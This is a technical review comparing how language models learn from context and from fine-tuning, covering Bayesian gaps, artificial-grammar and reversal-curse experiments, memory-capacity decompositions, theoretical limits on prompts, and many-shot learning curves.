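Fine-tuning would have a posterior over weights and in-context learning would have one over sources of text, so the two methods have to be compared by their forecasts. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, prove that when a model receives the same data in its context or through fine-tuning, the method with the smaller gap to the Bayesian forecast does better by exactly the difference between the gaps. If the Bayesian forecast for a coin landing heads is 0.68, a model that forecasts 0.6 from context has a gap of 0.020 bits, and one that forecasts 0.8 after fine-tuning has a gap of 0.058 bits, so learning from context does better by 0.038 bits.

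By this measure, in-context learning is less Bayesian than fine-tuning if its gap to Bayes is larger on the same data. Fan argues that both methods approximate the same posterior predictive. But the argument applies to fine-tuning on samples from the posterior predictive, and a developer usually has only a small dataset from the source. Fitting such a dataset too closely discards the prior. For example, after a coin lands heads twice in a row, the best-fitting probability of heads is 1, but a learner with a uniform prior forecasts heads with a probability of 0.75.

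Chlon and Huang found that whether a trained network or an in-context learner predicts better can depend on the amount of data. They compared the two at predicting air pressure on wing sections. With 128 designs, the trained network did better in every run. With 32, the in-context learner did better in two runs out of three. The two learners were different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how the data were supplied.

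### Learning an artificial grammar

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison, using 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. The models learned artificial languages, which could not have appeared in their pretraining data.

Each language comes from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that expand symbols into other symbols until only tokens remain. One grammar has three symbols at its lowest level. The first becomes "3 1" or "1 2 3", the second "6 5" or "6 4 5", and the third "9 8 7" or "8 7", each with probability one half. Higher levels determine the order of these pieces. The researchers combined two grammars with three sets of tokens (digits, letters, and tokens that barely appear in pretraining data) to make six languages.

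The models received between 1 and 1,024 strings from a language, without instructions. For in-context learning, the researchers joined the strings with separators and placed them before each test string. For fine-tuning, they trained all of a model's weights on the strings for up to 50 passes. They then compared the two methods, using the number of passes or repetitions that worked best for each.

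The test measures whether a model gives valid new strings a lower loss than near misses. The researchers made the near misses by adding, deleting or replacing one token and checking that the result broke the grammar. The score is the chance that a random valid string has a lower loss than a random near miss, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A falling loss on valid strings would not by itself show that the model can distinguish them from near misses, because the loss on near misses often falls too.

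All the fine-tuned models eventually scored above 0.99 on the language they had learned, typically after about 512 strings. In-context learning scores varied much more. With up to 32 examples, model family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. With the same number of examples, fine-tuning did better in most models, and its lead grew as examples were added. The two methods scored similarly in Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B.

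In-context learning scores also depended more on the choice of tokens than on the choice of grammar, and they were worst with rarely seen tokens. A Bayesian learner that treated the tokens as arbitrary labels would do equally well with any of them, so the models evidently did not learn this way. Small transformers had similar trouble with relabelled arithmetic.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested the models on altered languages, in which one to five of the grammar's rules were changed. Fine-tuning and in-context learning did about equally well, and both did well only when a single rule was changed. This is weak evidence about generalisation, because the models received no examples of the altered languages. If "1 2 3" becomes "1 3 2", a learner that has mastered the original grammar should treat the new strings as errors, so a low score may reflect accurate learning.

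Finally, the researchers compared the losses that the two methods gave to the same strings. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples rose. They concluded that the two methods learn a language differently as they get better at it. But a falling correlation doesn't prove that the two methods are approaching different probabilities. In the grammar described above, the true loss is about 0.6 bits per token for almost every valid string, with typical differences of only about 5%. Once a model is close to the true probabilities, small errors could therefore account for much of the remaining variation in its losses.

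The near-miss test measures how well a model ranks strings, not how accurate its probabilities are, so a model could score 1 and still have a large gap to Bayes. The results show that fine-tuning was better at recognising the grammar, but not that it was more Bayesian.

None of the models was instruction-tuned, and the researchers did not search widely for the best learning rates. They expect fine-tuning to keep its lead in larger models because both methods would improve. But in their experiments, fine-tuning already brought every model close to a perfect score, and larger models did not consistently do better after it. In-context learning has more room to improve, so the gap could close.

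### Reversals and deductions

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ran a different kind of test in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked it about things that followed from those facts. The model often did better when the facts were in its prompt.

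One dataset describes fictional celebrities. The fine-tuning sentences began with a name and ended with a description, such as the director of a certain film. The test was to identify the name from the description. With the whole dataset in its context, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, well below chance, because it chose other names that had appeared as answers in training. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

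Context also had a clear advantage on syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to infer that all troff are yomp. Its advantage was smaller on simple comparisons, such as inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp.

The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in invented words. Here fine-tuning did lead to some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. In-context learning was still better on reversals and syllogisms, even though the researchers put only about an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly to avoid the interference that longer contexts caused. When the only fact about a category was its parent category, both methods did poorly.

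The reversal failure could come from the network's prior, even if gradient descent follows Bayes' rule over the weights. The failure looks like a clear departure from Bayesian reasoning because anyone who learns that a person directed a film should also become more confident that the film's director is that person. But if the network's architecture makes "name, then description" and "description, then name" nearly independent under the prior, even an exact posterior over the weights would carry little information from one to the other.

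### Why the verdicts differ

In the grammar experiments, the model has to learn a distribution from many samples. Pretraining doesn't teach it which strings are valid, so repeated passes over the data help. In the experiments on facts, the answer follows from a single statement by a familiar kind of inference. When the statement is in context, the model can draw that inference using reasoning it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on the statement makes it more probable, but may not make its consequences more probable.

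How well in-context learning works also depends on the model and on how familiar the material is. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated the test on invented categories with a smaller Gemini model, in-context learning did worse than fine-tuning on some types of question, including syllogisms. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words significantly reduced the larger model's accuracy when learning from context.

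Some earlier studies disagreed because they compared the two methods under unequal conditions. Ghosh and colleagues point to studies that favoured in-context learning but fine-tuned for only one to five passes over the data, and to others that favoured fine-tuning but gave it more examples or a model of a different size.

The most capable model in these comparisons, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is far behind the frontier models of late 2026. Lampinen and colleagues expected their results to extend to other models but called for tests on reasoning models. A reasoning model could write out the reversal or deduction before answering, which might help after fine-tuning as well as in context.

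### Speed, accuracy, generalisation and forgetting

In-context learning often does better than fine-tuning when examples are few. Lampinen and colleagues taught Gemini an invented operation similar to differentiation, which turned sin into "meep" and bˣ into xᵇ. In-context learning generally did better with a handful of examples, but its results hardly changed as examples were added, while fine-tuning kept improving. The grammar experiments are a partial exception. Fine-tuning usually did better there even with the same number of examples, though it could train on each string dozens of times.

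Fine-tuning tends to reach higher final accuracy than in-context learning when examples are plentiful and the test data resemble the training data. The grammar scores above 0.99 are the clearest case. Chlon and Huang found a similar advantage for fine-tuning in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, of at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. The data fitted inside the model's context window, so in-context learning fell short because of how the model used its context.

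Neither method generalises better in every respect. Models are better at drawing out the consequences of facts given in context than of facts learned by fine-tuning, at least if they are capable enough. But on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better even when the test sentences came from different genres than the training sentences.

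Changing the fine-tuning data can shrink or reverse in-context learning's advantage on facts, so that advantage does not reflect a fixed limit of gradient descent. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training documents, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then came close to in-context learning on the celebrity reversals and did better in many of the tests on invented categories. The original documents already implied the added statements, so the gain came from making those implications explicit.

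Forgetting is mainly a problem for fine-tuning, because removing a prompt restores the original model. According to *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026), a mathematical analysis of networks with linear attention, fine-tuning on one task can make a model worse at learning other tasks from context. The paper also notes that when examples are few, a model fine-tuned on a task can do better on it without examples in the prompt than the original model does with them.

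*ReasonCACHE* (2026) takes an approach between the two, using gradient descent to train entries in the key-value cache while keeping the model's weights fixed. The new skill can still benefit from many passes over the data. But the trained entries do not change while the model is in use, and how to keep updating them is an open problem.

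## What a capacity limit other than context length could be

On passages that fit inside its context window, GPT-2 learned less from its prompt than from fine-tuning. A longer window would not have helped, because the model already had all the data. Dearnaley's possibility (c) is a limit of this kind. But "capacity" can refer to several things, and more of one does not make up for a lack of another.

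### Four kinds of capacity

To learn from a long prompt, a model has to store the evidence, use the relevant parts of it, do enough computation to work out what they imply, and have a hypothesis that fits. Any one of these can fail while the others work:

- The memory can run out of bits. Suppose a model with a fixed-size memory reads a long directory of random door codes. Once the memory is full, storing a new code means losing part of an old one.
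- The model can fail to use what it has stored. A transformer's cache might contain the whole directory, while attention spreads its weight over many similar names and blends their codes.
- The model can do too little computation per token. In the example with four proteins, Gemma 4 31B found the exact posterior only when it could write out its reasoning.
- The fixed weights can put the right hypothesis out of reach. However many flips of a coin with a bias of 0.6 the two-bias learner receives, its forecast settles near 0.8.

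A larger memory would help only with the full directory, while the transformer needs better attention, Gemma needs room to write, and the two-bias learner needs different weights. Byrnes's objection to learning from context was about missing hypotheses.

### Bits stored and bits used

Chlon and Huang derived an exact formula that separates what a memory holds from how well a model uses it. Let D be the data, Z the memory that the model builds from them, and Q the outcome it then has to predict. The model's forecast is p₀ without the data and p with the memory, and P stands for the true probabilities. The gain is the number of bits by which the data reduce the loss on Q. Bringing in the true probabilities, which cancel out, splits the gain into three parts:

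`log₂ p(Q|Z)/p₀(Q) = log₂ P(Q|Z)/P(Q) + log₂ P(Q)/p₀(Q) − log₂ P(Q|Z)/p(Q|Z)`

Averaging over data and outcomes gives

`expected gain = bits stored about the query + prior repair − decoding loss`

The bits stored are the mutual information between Z and Q, which is how much the memory would reduce the loss of an ideal reader who knew the true probabilities. Prior repair is the KL divergence between the true frequencies of the outcomes and the model's forecast before it received any data. A prompt can correct that forecast without containing information about the particular question, for example by showing the format of the answers. Chlon and Huang use this to explain why examples with random labels help. Decoding loss is the average KL divergence between the ideal reader's forecast and the model's. The formula holds for any model whose memory depends on Q only through the data.

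Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chance, and a model receives three flips but retains only the last. It forecasts heads with probability 0.6 before any flips, 0.6 if the last flip was heads, and 0.4 if it was tails. The best forecasts from the last flip alone are 0.68 after heads and 0.32 after tails.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Information in the three flips about the next one | 0.181 |
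| Prior repair | +0.029 |
| Storage loss, from forgetting two flips | −0.085 |
| Decoding loss | −0.020 |
| Expected gain | 0.105 |

Storage loss is the useful information that the memory drops. Storage loss and decoding loss add up to the gap between the model and a Bayesian predictor that has the true prior.

Too little computation and missing hypotheses both cause decoding loss. After many flips of a coin with a bias of 0.6, the two-bias learner forecasts 0.8 and has a decoding loss of about 0.15 bits per flip, although its memory is missing no information. So a large decoding loss shows that the model used its memory poorly, but we can't tell the reason from the loss alone.

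### Caches and fixed-size memories

A transformer's cache loses none of the text as long as the context fits in the window. In the first layer, the keys and values depend only on each token and its position. For almost any setting of the weights, different tokens produce different keys and values, so anyone with the cache could recover the text exactly. Rounding the stored values doesn't prevent this. In Llama-3-70B, the first layer alone stores 32,768 bits per token, while identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes only 17 bits.

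Any shortfall inside the window must therefore be decoding loss. Chlon and Huang used the same reasoning to get their figures for GPT-2. The cache keeps all the information in the data, and no method can gain more than that. If fine-tuning on the same passages does better by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, the decoding loss in context must be at least that large. Chlon and Huang describe this loss as prior repair that the cache left unrealised, which suggests that GPT-2 failed to pick up the general character of the passages, not that it lost particular details.

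In other cases the window is the limit. Chlon and Huang trained a transformer with 104,194 weights on regression tasks and let its cache hold only the last 8 or 16 examples. The gain stopped growing once the context exceeded that length, and stayed within 0.9 bits of the maximum for such a window. Fine-tuning on 1,024 examples gained 10.7 of a possible 11.5 bits on blocks of 16 test examples. When all the examples fitted in the window, fine-tuning did not help, and the estimated decoding loss was only 0.27 to 0.43 bits per block.

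Recurrent models, such as LSTMs and Mamba, have a fixed-size memory, so they can have storage loss at any context length. If the memory holds C bits and the directory contains N random codes of 8 bits each, the memory can keep at most C/N bits per code on average, so the storage loss is at least 8 − C/N bits per question. A memory of a million bits could hold 125,000 codes perfectly, but with 250,000 codes it would lose at least 4 bits of each on average, regardless of training.

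A fixed-size memory is enough when the useful information fits in it. To predict a coin's flips, for instance, a model needs only the counts of heads and tails. Text is harder because a recurrent model has to discard details before it sees the question, while attention can search the whole cache afterwards. A transformer loses this advantage if its software evicts old cache entries to save space.

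Extra context can even make predictions worse. Chlon and Huang tested a network that predicts which points in space lie inside an object, using a grid of numbers as its memory. Given an initial set of points, the network had a loss of 4.99 bits per location at an important feature. Adding one patch of points that showed the feature cut the loss to 0.05 bits, but adding eight patches that missed the feature raised it to 9.06 bits. The extra patches cannot have removed information from the data, so they must have increased the storage loss, the decoding loss or both.

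### How much a prompt can specify

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) proves two limits that seem to conflict with a lossless cache. The amount a transformer can memorise from a prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length, and it has a ceiling however long the prompt is.

In their set-up, a prompt of n vectors comes before any one of k questions. Each question and each answer consists of m vectors, and the same prompt has to produce the right answer to every question. The prompt can be a soft prompt, a list of vectors that need not correspond to any tokens. Meyer and colleagues make three assumptions:

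1. No vector is longer than r.
2. Moving the prompt by a small distance moves the output by at most L times that distance.
3. An answer counts as right if it is within a distance ε of the target, where ε is less than a third of r.

The proof compares two counts. Prompts less than ε/L apart give almost the same answers, so there are at most about (3Lr/ε)^(dn) effectively different prompts, where d is the number of entries in a vector. There are about (r/3ε)^(dmk) clearly different sets of answers. If there are more sets of answers than prompts, no prompt can produce some of them. This happens when

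`mk > n × log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε)`

(The theorem as printed has k on the left, but the proof has mk.) Beyond this threshold, the proportion of answer sets that at least one prompt can produce falls exponentially as k grows.

The information in ordinary text grows at most linearly with its length. This follows without the theorem, because n tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 can carry at most 17n bits. The theorem shows that growth is also at most linear for soft prompts, even though a vector could in principle hold unlimited information in its decimal places.

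**The size of the linear bound.** BERT-base, a Google model from 2018, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, and its vectors have lengths of up to about 30. Meyer and colleagues give formulas for the sensitivity of an attention layer but no measured value of L for a whole model. We can estimate L roughly by setting ε and the sizes of the weight matrices to one and counting only the attention layers. For 512 tokens, L is then about 10⁵⁸, and each prompt vector could specify about 60 answer vectors. This estimate of L grows with the length of the prompt, but with the formula that works for every length, each prompt vector could specify about 9,400 answer vectors.

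A prompt that lists the questions and answers needs two vectors for every answer vector, which is far from either figure. The linear bound would not stop a model from memorising such a list.

To prove that a ceiling exists for prompts of any length, Meyer and colleagues treat a prompt as a distribution of vectors. Attention computes weighted averages, so repeating an entire prompt leaves its output unchanged if positions are ignored. To include positions, one can attach to each vector a number for its place in the sequence. In a long prompt, changing one vector barely alters the distribution. If the network's sensitivity to such changes is limited, only a finite number of distributions differ enough to change its output noticeably.

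For BERT-base, that threshold would be more than 10¹³⁶⁵ question-and-answer pairs even if L were 1, leaving aside a constant that the theorem does not specify. Realistic values of L are higher and would raise the threshold further. Meyer and colleagues present their result as the first formal proof of why transformers get worse in long contexts, but the threshold is far too high to explain failures at a million tokens.

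The ceiling is so high because the exponential in softmax lets one token outweigh a vast number of others. A trained model may use only a small part of that range. If the largest difference between two scores in an attention head is 10, one token can have at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of another. In a context of a million tokens, the best match would then get at most about 2% of the attention. This could limit learning from long prompts, but it depends on what the model learned in training.

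Neither result conflicts with the lossless cache. Two prompts can leave different entries in the cache and still lead to answers within ε of each other for every question. Meyer and colleagues' bounds therefore limit how much of the cached information a model can use, and any resulting loss is decoding loss.

### Which texts a prompt can produce

In a follow-up, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, replaced limited sensitivity with limited numerical precision. If a model rounds every number to a grid with spacing ε, a prompt of n vectors has at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dn) distinguishable values. Each leads to a single text, provided the model always picks the most probable token. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^N texts of length N. Some texts must therefore be out of reach once

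`N > n × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V`

and the proportion within reach falls exponentially beyond that length.

The researchers tested this by keeping a model's weights fixed and using gradient descent to find one to five prompt vectors that would make it reproduce a given text exactly. For each combination of text length and number of vectors, they tried 20 passages from books and 20 random strings. Success rates stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors.

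The table lists the theoretical maximum for four models, calculated from their published dimensions. It also lists the approximate measured length for each model, calculated from that maximum and the published ratio between the two.

| Model | Theoretical maximum (tokens per vector) | Measured on book text (tokens per vector) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 836 | 90 |
| Pythia 1B | 2,234 | 288 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,975 | 138 |
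| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,630 | 80 |

In the seven models compared, the bound was between 8 and 20 times the measured length. It fell to between 5 and 11 times after adjusting for the shape of the region the vectors occupy and for some tokens being easier to produce than others.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks. A vector in Pythia 160M has 768 numbers of 16 bits each, or 12,288 bits, and a random token from its vocabulary carries 15.6 bits. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a maximum of 787 tokens, slightly tighter than the theorem's 836. The measured lengths also come from book text, much of which a language model can predict unaided. Random strings are a better test of a bound on all possible texts, and they became unreachable at shorter lengths. The models therefore used a smaller share of the available bits than the ratios suggest. Some of the failures may also be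 due to the search, since gradient descent can miss a prompt that exists.

Meyer and colleagues also argue that the texts a model can produce from any prompt have a maximum length. They trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to a length that differed by model, then collapsed. But the maximum in their theorem is more than 10⁴¹⁵⁹ tokens for Pythia 160M, while the copying failures all happened inside the context window. The models more likely failed because their skill at copying short strings did not carry over to longer ones.

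The argument for a maximum also assumes that a model cannot distinguish two prompts that differ in only a small enough proportion of their tokens. Meyer and colleagues call one version of this assumption, which allows only deletions and duplications, trivially true for a proportion of 0.001%. But in a prompt of a million tokens, that is ten tokens, enough for a password or the word "not". A model that can find a password in a prompt of that length violates the assumption.

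### What a prompt can make a fixed model do

Some tasks may be impossible to learn in context for reasons unrelated to the number of bits. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) showed in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that adding a prompt before some text cannot change the relative attention that a layer gives to the tokens of that text. The prompt's tokens take a share of the attention, but the scores that determine how the rest is divided among the other tokens stay the same. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the prompt takes half the attention, their weights become 0.375 and 0.125, and the ratio is still three to one. The layer's output is now half its old output plus a contribution from the prompt. Fine-tuning can change the scores, and so can reverse the ratio.

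Petrov and colleagues concluded that a prompt can bring out or combine skills from pretraining, but cannot teach a task that needs new attention patterns. Fine-tuning as many weights as the prompt has adjustable values could be enough to learn such a task, so the number of values does not explain the limit. The restriction is looser in a deep network, because the prompt changes what the first layer passes on, and this can change the attention scores in later layers.

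Meyer and colleagues considered a transformer with only one layer and one attention head, and two questions that end with the same token. The prompt shifts both outputs in the same direction, so no prompt, however long, can produce certain pairs of answers. This is a capacity limit in Dearnaley's sense, but only for a network far simpler than a language model.

Ordinary tokens also give less control than free vectors. A vocabulary of ten tokens allows ten billion rules that assign an output token to each input token, but a one-token prompt can select at most ten of them. Petrov and colleagues designed a transformer in which a single free vector could select any rule. In LLaMA-7B, trying all 32,000 tokens as the prompt gave 24,426 different completions, while varying a single free vector gave at least 46,812.

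**Universal prompts.** Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function if it has the right vectors in front of its input. They also bounded the number of vectors needed for a given accuracy.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that even an untrained attention layer, with random weights, can approximate a broad class of smooth functions. The prompt in effect stores sample inputs with their outputs. Attention averages the stored outputs, giving the most weight to those whose inputs are closest to the new input. Greater accuracy requires a longer prompt, larger vectors or a wider network.

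This is compatible with the earlier restriction, because the prompt works as a lookup table and the relative attention within the input never has to change. It is also compatible with Meyer and colleagues' bounds, which hold for a fixed vector size and error tolerance.

*Universal In-Context Approximation By Prompting Fully Recurrent Models* (Petrov, Lamb and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to recurrent networks, which have a fixed-size memory. The storage limit still applies, but describing one function to a given accuracy takes a finite number of bits, and a large enough memory can hold them. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single finite-size transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt.

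These results show what some network could do with some prompt, but that network and prompt may be far from practical. Meyer and colleagues calculated that one published construction would need a prompt of more than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ numbers to memorise two short question-and-answer pairs. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), it was unclear whether gradient descent on typical data produces networks with this universal property. Writing a lookup-table prompt also requires knowing the target function in advance, whereas a model learning in context has to infer the function from the evidence.

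The limits are tighter for networks that training has made Bayesian. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a prompt as data that the network uses to update its prior, and conclude that only changing the weights can overcome some of the resulting limits. For example, no sequence of flips can raise the two-bias learner's forecast of heads above 0.8, so prompting can't make it match a coin with a bias of 0.9, but fine-tuning on flips from that coin could.

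A language model's hypothesis space is much larger, especially if prompts can combine existing skills, as Petrov and colleagues found. But if no combination of existing skills is enough for a task, the model could store every example perfectly and still not learn the task.

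## Whether learning stops before the context window is full

The known bounds on what a prompt can specify are too loose to show whether real models reach a capacity limit, so answering this requires experiments. In most of them, researchers add examples to a prompt and look for the point where performance stops improving. But an ideal learner also improves more slowly once it has learned most of what it can from the data.

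### How an ideal learner slows down

With a uniform prior on a coin's bias, n flips carry about

`½ log₂ n − 0.6 bits`

of information about that bias. This gives 2.7 bits for 100 flips and 4.4 bits for 1,000, so the last 900 flips together teach less than the first 100. By then, the learner's expected loss per flip is less than 0.001 bits above that of a predictor that knows the bias. Its learning curve looks flat, although it is still following Bayes' rule exactly.

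In a directory of random door codes, by contrast, the thousandth code contains as much new information as the first. If a model stopped learning new codes halfway through, it would have reached a real limit.

A flat loss curve is therefore evidence of a capacity limit only if the exact Bayesian predictor would still be improving, so that the model falls further behind it. More data from the same source never increases the average loss of a Bayesian predictor with the right prior, so a rise in average loss means that the model has the wrong prior or is using its context badly.

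### Falling behind the exact answer

Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, measured how far small transformers fall behind the exact Bayesian predictor as prompts get longer. Each prompt contained noisy points from a curve made by adding waves of up to ten frequencies, and the network had to infer how many frequencies there were and how strong each was. Joo and Klabjan trained the networks on prompts with 50 points, tested them on prompts with up to 100, and compared how many points the transformer and the Bayesian predictor needed to reach the same error.

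To reach the easier error levels, which took up to about 19 points on average, the transformer needed at most 10% more points than the Bayesian predictor. To reach its lowest errors, it needed about 45% more. Its error kept falling as it received more points, but the difference between its predictions and the Bayesian ones levelled off early.

Joo and Klabjan describe this as a growing inefficiency intrinsic to in-context learning, but a constant gap in error is enough to produce it. Suppose the Bayesian predictor's avoidable error after t examples is 1/t, and the transformer's is 1/t + 0.002. To reach an error of 0.02, the Bayesian predictor needs 50 examples and the transformer needs 56. To reach 0.005, they need 200 and 334, even though each new example reduces both errors by the same amount. A constant gap is closer to Dearnaley's possibility (b), a worse approximation throughout, than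 to (c), which would make the gap grow.

The proof that the inefficiency must increase assumes that the gap never falls below some fixed level. That level can be very low, and Feder and Urbanke's eight-layer networks ended with almost no gap.

Joo and Klabjan's transformers fell sharply behind once prompts were more than twice as long as those in training. That looks like (c), but the networks had never trained on such long prompts. Larger networks and longer training prompts narrowed the gap but didn't change the shape of its curve.

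### An artificial language with a known floor

Some large language models also get worse as prompts grow. In an appendix to their grammar experiments, Ghosh and colleagues gave models up to 1,536 strings from an artificial language, or about 77,000 tokens. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have windows of 128,000 tokens, stopped improving, and their loss then began to rise when their windows were at most about 60% full. Llama 2 and OPT models, with windows of 4,000 and 2,000 tokens, filled their windows before their loss levelled off.

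Whether Qwen and Llama 3.1 stopped too early depends on how much more they could have learned about the language. Each string comes from a series of choices between two equally likely rules, and each choice adds one bit. Half the strings are short and take 23 choices, and the other half are long and take 36, so the average is 29.5 bits. The average string has 48.75 tokens, so no learner can get its average loss below about 0.605 bits per token.

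An ideal learner would get close to that floor early. Writing out the grammar's 20 rules takes roughly 250 bits. By Ortega and colleagues' bound, a Bayesian learner that gave the grammar a prior probability of 2⁻²⁵⁰ would incur at most 250 bits of extra loss in total from not knowing the grammar at the start, or about 0.003 bits per token over the 1,536 strings. A model whose loss levelled off at 0.605 bits would have finished learning, so only a higher plateau would suggest a limit.

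Ghosh and colleagues instead defined the limit of in-context learning as the point where the loss on new strings met the loss on strings already in the prompt. But a learner that had mastered the language would also have the same loss on both kinds of string, because the strings are independent.

The near-miss scores are more informative. In-context learning came close to fine-tuning's almost perfect scores in Qwen but not in Llama 3.1. Qwen may therefore have had little left to learn when it levelled off, while Llama probably stopped improving when it still had more to learn.

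Mastering the language would not explain why the loss later rose, since an ideal learner's loss would have stayed at its minimum. Repeating the examples in the prompt also made results worse. Extra length may therefore hurt performance even when it adds no information, although a learner that mistook the copies for new evidence would also do worse.

### Prompts with hundreds of examples

Performance often shows the same rise and fall in experiments on ordinary tasks. For translation involving languages with little training data, *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) reports that gains levelled off after about 16,000 to 66,000 tokens of examples, and that results got worse as prompts came close to filling the context window.

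In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), accuracy peaked and then fell as examples were added to the prompt, with a sharp drop beyond 900. Three examples in the prompt worked as well as instruction tuning on 5,000. But tuning kept improving with more data, so there was evidently more to learn from the task when in-context learning got worse.

*ReasonCACHE* reports that adding examples to the prompt eventually lowered a Llama 2 model's accuracy on school maths problems. When the researchers instead trained cache entries on the examples and kept the network frozen, accuracy kept rising with more examples and ended about 45 percentage points above the best prompt. This suggests that the network could make good use of a better cache than the one it produced by reading the examples once.

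Other flat curves have simpler explanations. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) compared prompts with 8 examples to prompts with 250 or 400 on three maths and science tests. Scores went from 86.3% to 82.3% on the first test, from 94.5% to 95.1% on the second, and from 57.1% to 56.7% on the third. Pretraining had already covered these skills extensively, so the examples added little, and the longer prompts led to more answers in the wrong format. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) found that performance on open-ended tasks generally kept improving up to 128 examples, the most it tested. Those tasks have longer answers, so each example contains more to learn.

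A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean a model has failed to learn. According to *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy at sorting images into four classes fell from 88% to 12% when it was given a handful of examples. When the researchers used arbitrary labels, which the model could learn only from the prompt, its accuracy rose with the number of examples. The examples with ordinary labels had somehow disrupted a skill the model already had.

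Longer windows still help more recent models. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared versions of Claude Opus 4.8 with windows of 200,000 and a million tokens on 42 tasks, each run for 12 hours. The million-token version led by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, even though both could keep notes in files. Context beyond 200,000 tokens was useful, but it may have helped the model keep track of its earlier work more than learn anything new.

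### Keeping many items apart

To learn from a long prompt, a model has to remember which fact belongs to which thing. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested this with lists that randomly paired names with tasks. After some filler text, the model had to give the task paired with one of the names. An ideal learner would answer correctly however long the list was.

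Ravulapalli and Chadha recorded the number of pairs at which recall fell to halfway between its level for a single pair and chance. Across 11 models with up to 3 billion weights, this number grew roughly as the number of weights to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size would increase the number of pairs by about three quarters. The exponent is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 1.25.

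A coarser test that included larger models did not show a steady increase with size. Pythia models scored between 3 and 6 pairs, whether they had 410 million weights or 12 billion. Qwen2.5 went from 3 pairs at 0.5 billion weights to at least 24, the test's maximum, at 3 billion, then back to 16 at 7 billion. The two tests also gave different scores for some models. For example, OPT 1.3B, an older Meta model, scored 10 on one and 38 on the other.

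A list of 24 pairs takes about a hundred tokens, so these failures happen long before the window is full. Because the cache still contains every pair, the failures are decoding losses.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found a similarly early failure in much newer models. They gave 205 models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. The median limit for reliable counting was 50 items, and the highest was 627. The median model reached its limit after filling 0.045% of its context window. Across release years, the median window grew about 80-fold, while the median counting limit grew only 1.6-fold. Turning on reasoning left the median limit unchanged, although it used 224 times as many tokens.

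Dai and Fan also looked inside six open models. Beyond the counting limit, a linear readout of the early layers still rose with the true count, but a readout of the last layer fell. The early layers held some information that didn't reach the answer, so this too looks like decoding loss.

The counting limit changes with the separator between items, so it is not a fixed number of slots in memory. One frontier model could count to 89 when the items were separated by commas, but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs. Counting identical items is also unusually hard for attention, which computes weighted averages. The average of 50 identical values is the same as the average of 500, so the network has to get the number from something else, such as the position encodings.

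Many kinds of learning do not require an exact count. A forecast for a coin depends mainly on the proportion of heads, which an average captures well. A model that couldn't tell 256 flips from 260 could still forecast the next one almost as well as a model that kept an exact count. Dai and Fan present the link between counting and longer tasks as a hypothesis.

### Learning new material from documents

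CL-bench, a benchmark by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests whether models can learn new knowledge. Experts wrote 500 contexts about invented or obscure subjects, such as the legal system of a fictional country, the rules of a new game or the results of an experiment. They also wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on these contexts. Inputs average about 10,000 tokens.

When Dou and colleagues removed the contexts, the solving rate was below 1%. With the contexts, ten frontier models of the time solved 17.2% of tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. By May 2026, GPT-5.4 held the record at 27.9%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.8%. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

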